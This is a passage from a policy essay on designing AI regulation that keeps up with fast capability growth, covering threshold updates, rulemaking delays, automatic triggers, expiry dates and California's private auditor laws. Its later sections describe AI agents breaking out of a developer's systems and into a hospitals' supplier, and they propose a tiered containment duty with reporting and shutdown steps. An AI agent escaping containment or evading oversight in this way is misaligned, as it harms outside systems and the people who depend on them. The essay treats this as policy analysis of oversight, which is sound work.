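| Officials can move a threshold | The European Commission's power over the 10^25 FLOP line | Yes | Governments and developers that want a higher line | A small expert team |
| Regular review | SB 53's yearly recommendations | Yes, if the legislature agrees | Whoever lobbies the legislature | Few |
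| Broad power to make rules | New York's power to add reporting duties | Only as far as the law allows | Companies that know more than the officials | Many engineers and lawyers |
| Automatic trigger | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | Only if the law includes a way back | Whoever designs the test or can cheat on it | Testers |
| Expiry date | The time limit on the Commission's power to amend the AI Act | It loosens by default | Anyone who can block a vote | Almost none |
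| Licensed private verifiers | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes | The companies that pay them | Supervisors who can check the verifiers |
| Duty that waits for cheap compliance | The first draft of the EU's Omnibus | Usually only the start date moves | Whoever supplies the compliance tools | People who can test the tools |

### Letting officials change the rules

The Institute for Law & AI explains that the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has three months to object and can extend that to six. The Commission could therefore make a change in well under a year, although France and Germany want it to raise the threshold, not lower it. The power is narrow, and Winter and Bullock point out that the Commission cannot use it to change the Act's basic choice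 to regulate models instead of companies.

American agencies are often slower. They normally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them, and publish the final rule 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. According to the Institute for Law & AI, going from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years, and a White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Even during a nine-month process, anything that doubles every four months would grow nearly fivefold. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on chip sales to China. Congress could also shorten the process by law or set a deadline for the final rule.

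The courts are another obstacle. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued because they thought motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. If Congress passed a law on "frontier models" without clearly saying who could update the definition, a developer could challenge every update in court.

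Congress can mostly avoid this by giving an agency explicit permission. But if the agency could change only the number of FLOP, that permission would be useless if training compute stopped being a good measure. The Supreme Court might also find permission to regulate any AI the agency considered dangerous too broad. A sensible compromise would be for Congress to let the agency choose among several named measures, such as compute, research spending and test results, and to limit the duties it could attach to them.

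SB 1047 had a useful safeguard against slow officials. California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from January 2027, but the original 10^26 FLOP would have stayed in force until the agency acted, so the law would always have had a threshold. However, an agency under pressure could have kept an outdated threshold by doing nothing. A better fallback would lower the threshold by a fixed amount each year unless officials gave reasons to keep it.

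SB 53 has a weaker arrangement. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53). Yet under SB 53 the state's Department of Technology can only recommend updates each year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). If it recommended a lower threshold in January 2027, the legislature would probably pass the change in September at the earliest, and the change would usually take effect in January 2028. The process would add another 12 months, or three doublings at the recent pace.

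New York's power to add reporting requirements works much faster, but it gives unelected officials more influence. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off for AI, provided that the legislature limits the agency's powers and monitors their use closely. The other risk is that the officials depend on the companies for information. An agency with three engineers will tend to write the rule that the best-prepared company suggests, even if nobody does anything improper.

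### Duties that start or end by themselves

Automatic triggers avoid most of this delay because the legislature has already made the decision. Leicht makes the best case against them in *A Moving Target*, written in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws. He argues that any trigger condition will be either vague, such as the opinion of an expert panel, or so specific that developers can manipulate it.

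Leicht also doubts that other signs would give enough warning. Who owns AI chips reveals little about what comes next, because the same chips suit many kinds of AI. Effects on jobs or economic growth are easier to measure but might appear only after a sudden jump in ability.

A law also has to specify what happens when models become too capable for its test to measure. Suppose a law passed in early 2026 had imposed stricter duties on any model with a time horizon above a threshold of 40 hours. By May, METR's tests were unreliable above 16 hours, so a developer could have argued for months that nobody had shown its model to be above the threshold. The law should instead treat any model that is too capable for the test as above the threshold. This would cover some harmless models, but it would also give developers a reason to help build harder tests.

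Leicht's other objection is that lawmakers get little political credit for a law that does nothing until a later date. That is less of a problem if the first step takes effect immediately and only the stricter ones wait for a trigger. Public concern has also been much greater since the break-ins of 2026.

A rule with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. The Commission's power to amend the AI Act lasts five years at a time, although it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. An expiry date is meant to make lawmakers look at new evidence, but they may barely look. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Lawmakers may also fail to agree on a renewal, and a useful rule then disappears. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew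 it.

An expiry date therefore suits rules that would do a lot of harm if they were mistaken, such as a pause on training or a federal ban on state AI laws. It doesn't suit incident reporting, which costs little and is most valuable when officials have years of records to compare. Lawmakers could also put the expiry date on an exemption. For example, if small developers were exempt from testing for two years, they would have to start testing in the third year unless the legislature extended the exemption.

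### California's private verifiers

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, are meant to avoid government delays by relying on private experts. The state decides who is qualified to examine AI companies, and the examiners develop their own methods. A good examiner could add a test for a newly discovered danger within days, while an agency might need a year to add the same test to a regulation.

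AB 1405 covers ordinary auditors, who check whether a company has the controls that state law requires. They will have to join a public register and keep their reports for at least ten years. They cannot review their own earlier work or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. SB 813 adds a higher tier, called independent verification organisations, for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

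The Government Operations Agency can update the system without new legislation. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows that the agency must regularly revise its criteria for verifiers as technology and best practice change. The agency can also suspend a verifier or end its status for misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. But the law does not require developers to hire a verifier. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the court can consider an audit, but the audit does not settle the case. That gives companies some reason to pay for an audit, and perhaps to choose a lenient verifier.

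The system has also been slow to arrive. SB 813 began in February 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and gave the agency until January 2028, almost three years later, to publish its criteria. The marked-up drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the deadline for the register slipped from January 2027 to January 2029 as the bill went through the legislature. Newsom's order of 18 September moved the deadline for the criteria up to 1 May 2027 and the deadline for the register to later that year at the latest. The criteria are now due eight months sooner, which is enough time for two doublings at the recent pace.

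One reason for the slow start is that hardly anyone was doing this work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several earlier California bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements before passing. Business groups had called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it had no proper standards. That was fair, but without mandatory audits, few people had a reason to become auditors. Illinois may now break this deadlock by accident. Its mandatory audits start in January 2028, soon after California's register is due to open, so a developer like Alder could use the register to find an auditor.

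Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to follow existing standards and accept similar audits where it can. OpenAI supported both bills.

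### Who pays the verifier

The biggest weakness is that the companies can choose and pay their own verifiers. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but a company that dislikes the result can hire someone else next year. This is worse because there are only about seven frontier developers in the world, so a verifier that worked for three of them could lose a third of its income by upsetting one. The final version of AB 1405 also dropped a rule against auditors taking a job with the company within 12 months of finishing an audit, and now only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

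There is good evidence from pollution control that changing who pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

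AI is harder to check than chimney smoke because two testers can reasonably disagree. But the same arrangement should remove much of the pressure on verifiers. California should assign the verifiers, as its November report suggests, and pay them from a pooled fund, as Anthropic has proposed. A levy on the largest developers should finance the fund.

According to UA.News, the November report also proposes making verification compulsory and having verifiers turn state standards into tests. Verifiers would send the full results to state regulators. These changes would make the system much more useful, but private organisations would decide in detail what the law required. The state should be able to reject new tests, and verifiers should have to explain why they drop any.

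### Staffing the agency

Private verifiers reduce the number of experts the state needs, but someone must still be able to tell good verifiers from bad ones. An earlier draft of SB 813 gave this work to a seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected, arguing that seven people could not understand AI in medicine, banking, transport and every other field. The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency and adds working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will bring knowledge the state lacks, but they will also help choose who inspects their employers.

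Money could be a problem too. Auditors' registration fees will help pay for the register, but the law lets the agency decide how much to charge. If 20 auditors each paid $10,000 a year, the fees would total $200,000, roughly the cost of one experienced engineer. Winter and Bullock also think state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed information about frontier models securely. If California wants unredacted test results, it needs to start hiring before the legislature enacts the new duties.

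### Waiting until compliance is cheap

A law could also delay a duty until companies can comply with it cheaply. The European Commission proposed something similar in its first draft of the Omnibus in November 2025. The high-risk duties would have started some months after officials confirmed that technical standards and other aids were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Lawmakers kept only the fixed dates, which made planning easier for companies. Tying the start date to the standards would also have given anyone involved in writing them a way to delay the duties.

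A newer version of the idea would delay a duty until software can do the compliance work. Suppose a safety report costs a small developer $200,000 in staff time, and the duty starts once an approved program can produce one of equal quality for $20,000. If the cost halved every six months, the duty would start in about 20 months. This is attractive because the same progress that makes models more capable would also make the rule cheaper to follow, so the rule would tighten at roughly the right time without much political effort.

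But the companies best placed to build such software may be the ones the rule would cover, and they could keep it expensive or not sell it. Officials would also have to check that the program finds real problems and doesn't just write convincing reports. This trigger makes sense for extending paperwork to smaller companies, but not for protection against a model that could attack hospitals, because that protection is worth having even when it is expensive. No AI law in the EU or the US appears to use such a trigger yet.

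### A duty that tightens in three steps

The following illustration is not part of any law or bill. It combines several of these designs and covers one danger, AI agents that break out of a developer's systems.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training passes 10^25 FLOP, or the regulator designates a smaller model | An agent breaks into an outside system, or the model passes the regulator's hacking test or is too capable for it to measure | A second break-in within a year, or a failed outside check |
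| Who decides | The developer, from its own count, or the regulator for a smaller model | The regulator, within 14 days of the report or test; if it does nothing, the step applies | The head of the regulator, in writing, within three days |
| What the developer must do | Record what its agents do and report any break-in within 48 hours | Have a verifier assigned by the regulator approve its containment | Stop running the model's agents, except for supervised repairs |
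| Deadline | The day training passes the line, or the day of designation | 30 days after the decision | 24 hours after the order |
| Appeal | To the regulator within 30 days, with evidence that the model is too weak to matter | To an independent panel that must rule within 21 days; the duty applies meanwhile | To a judge at any time; the order ends after 14 days unless a judge extends it |

A developer would move down one step if it went a year without a break-in and passed an outside check. The regulator would replace the hacking test every year and pay the verifiers from a levy on developers.

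In the earlier example, Alder's agents broke into the hospitals' supplier on 5 February 2027. Alder would have to report the break-in by 7 February, and the regulator would have until 21 February to decide. Alder's containment would then need approval by 23 March, nine days before the planned release. The whole process would take at most 46 days, enough time for about 1.3-fold growth if the doubling time is four months. That would still be too slow for the first weekend, when officials would need a separate emergency power.

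The duty would depend on Alder reporting the break-in honestly, so the law would need to fine companies heavily for hiding break-ins and protect employees who reveal them. The regulator would also need enough verifiers to check several companies at once. If it had too few, it should be able to extend the 30 days once, but only for a developer that kept its agents off the internet in the meantime.
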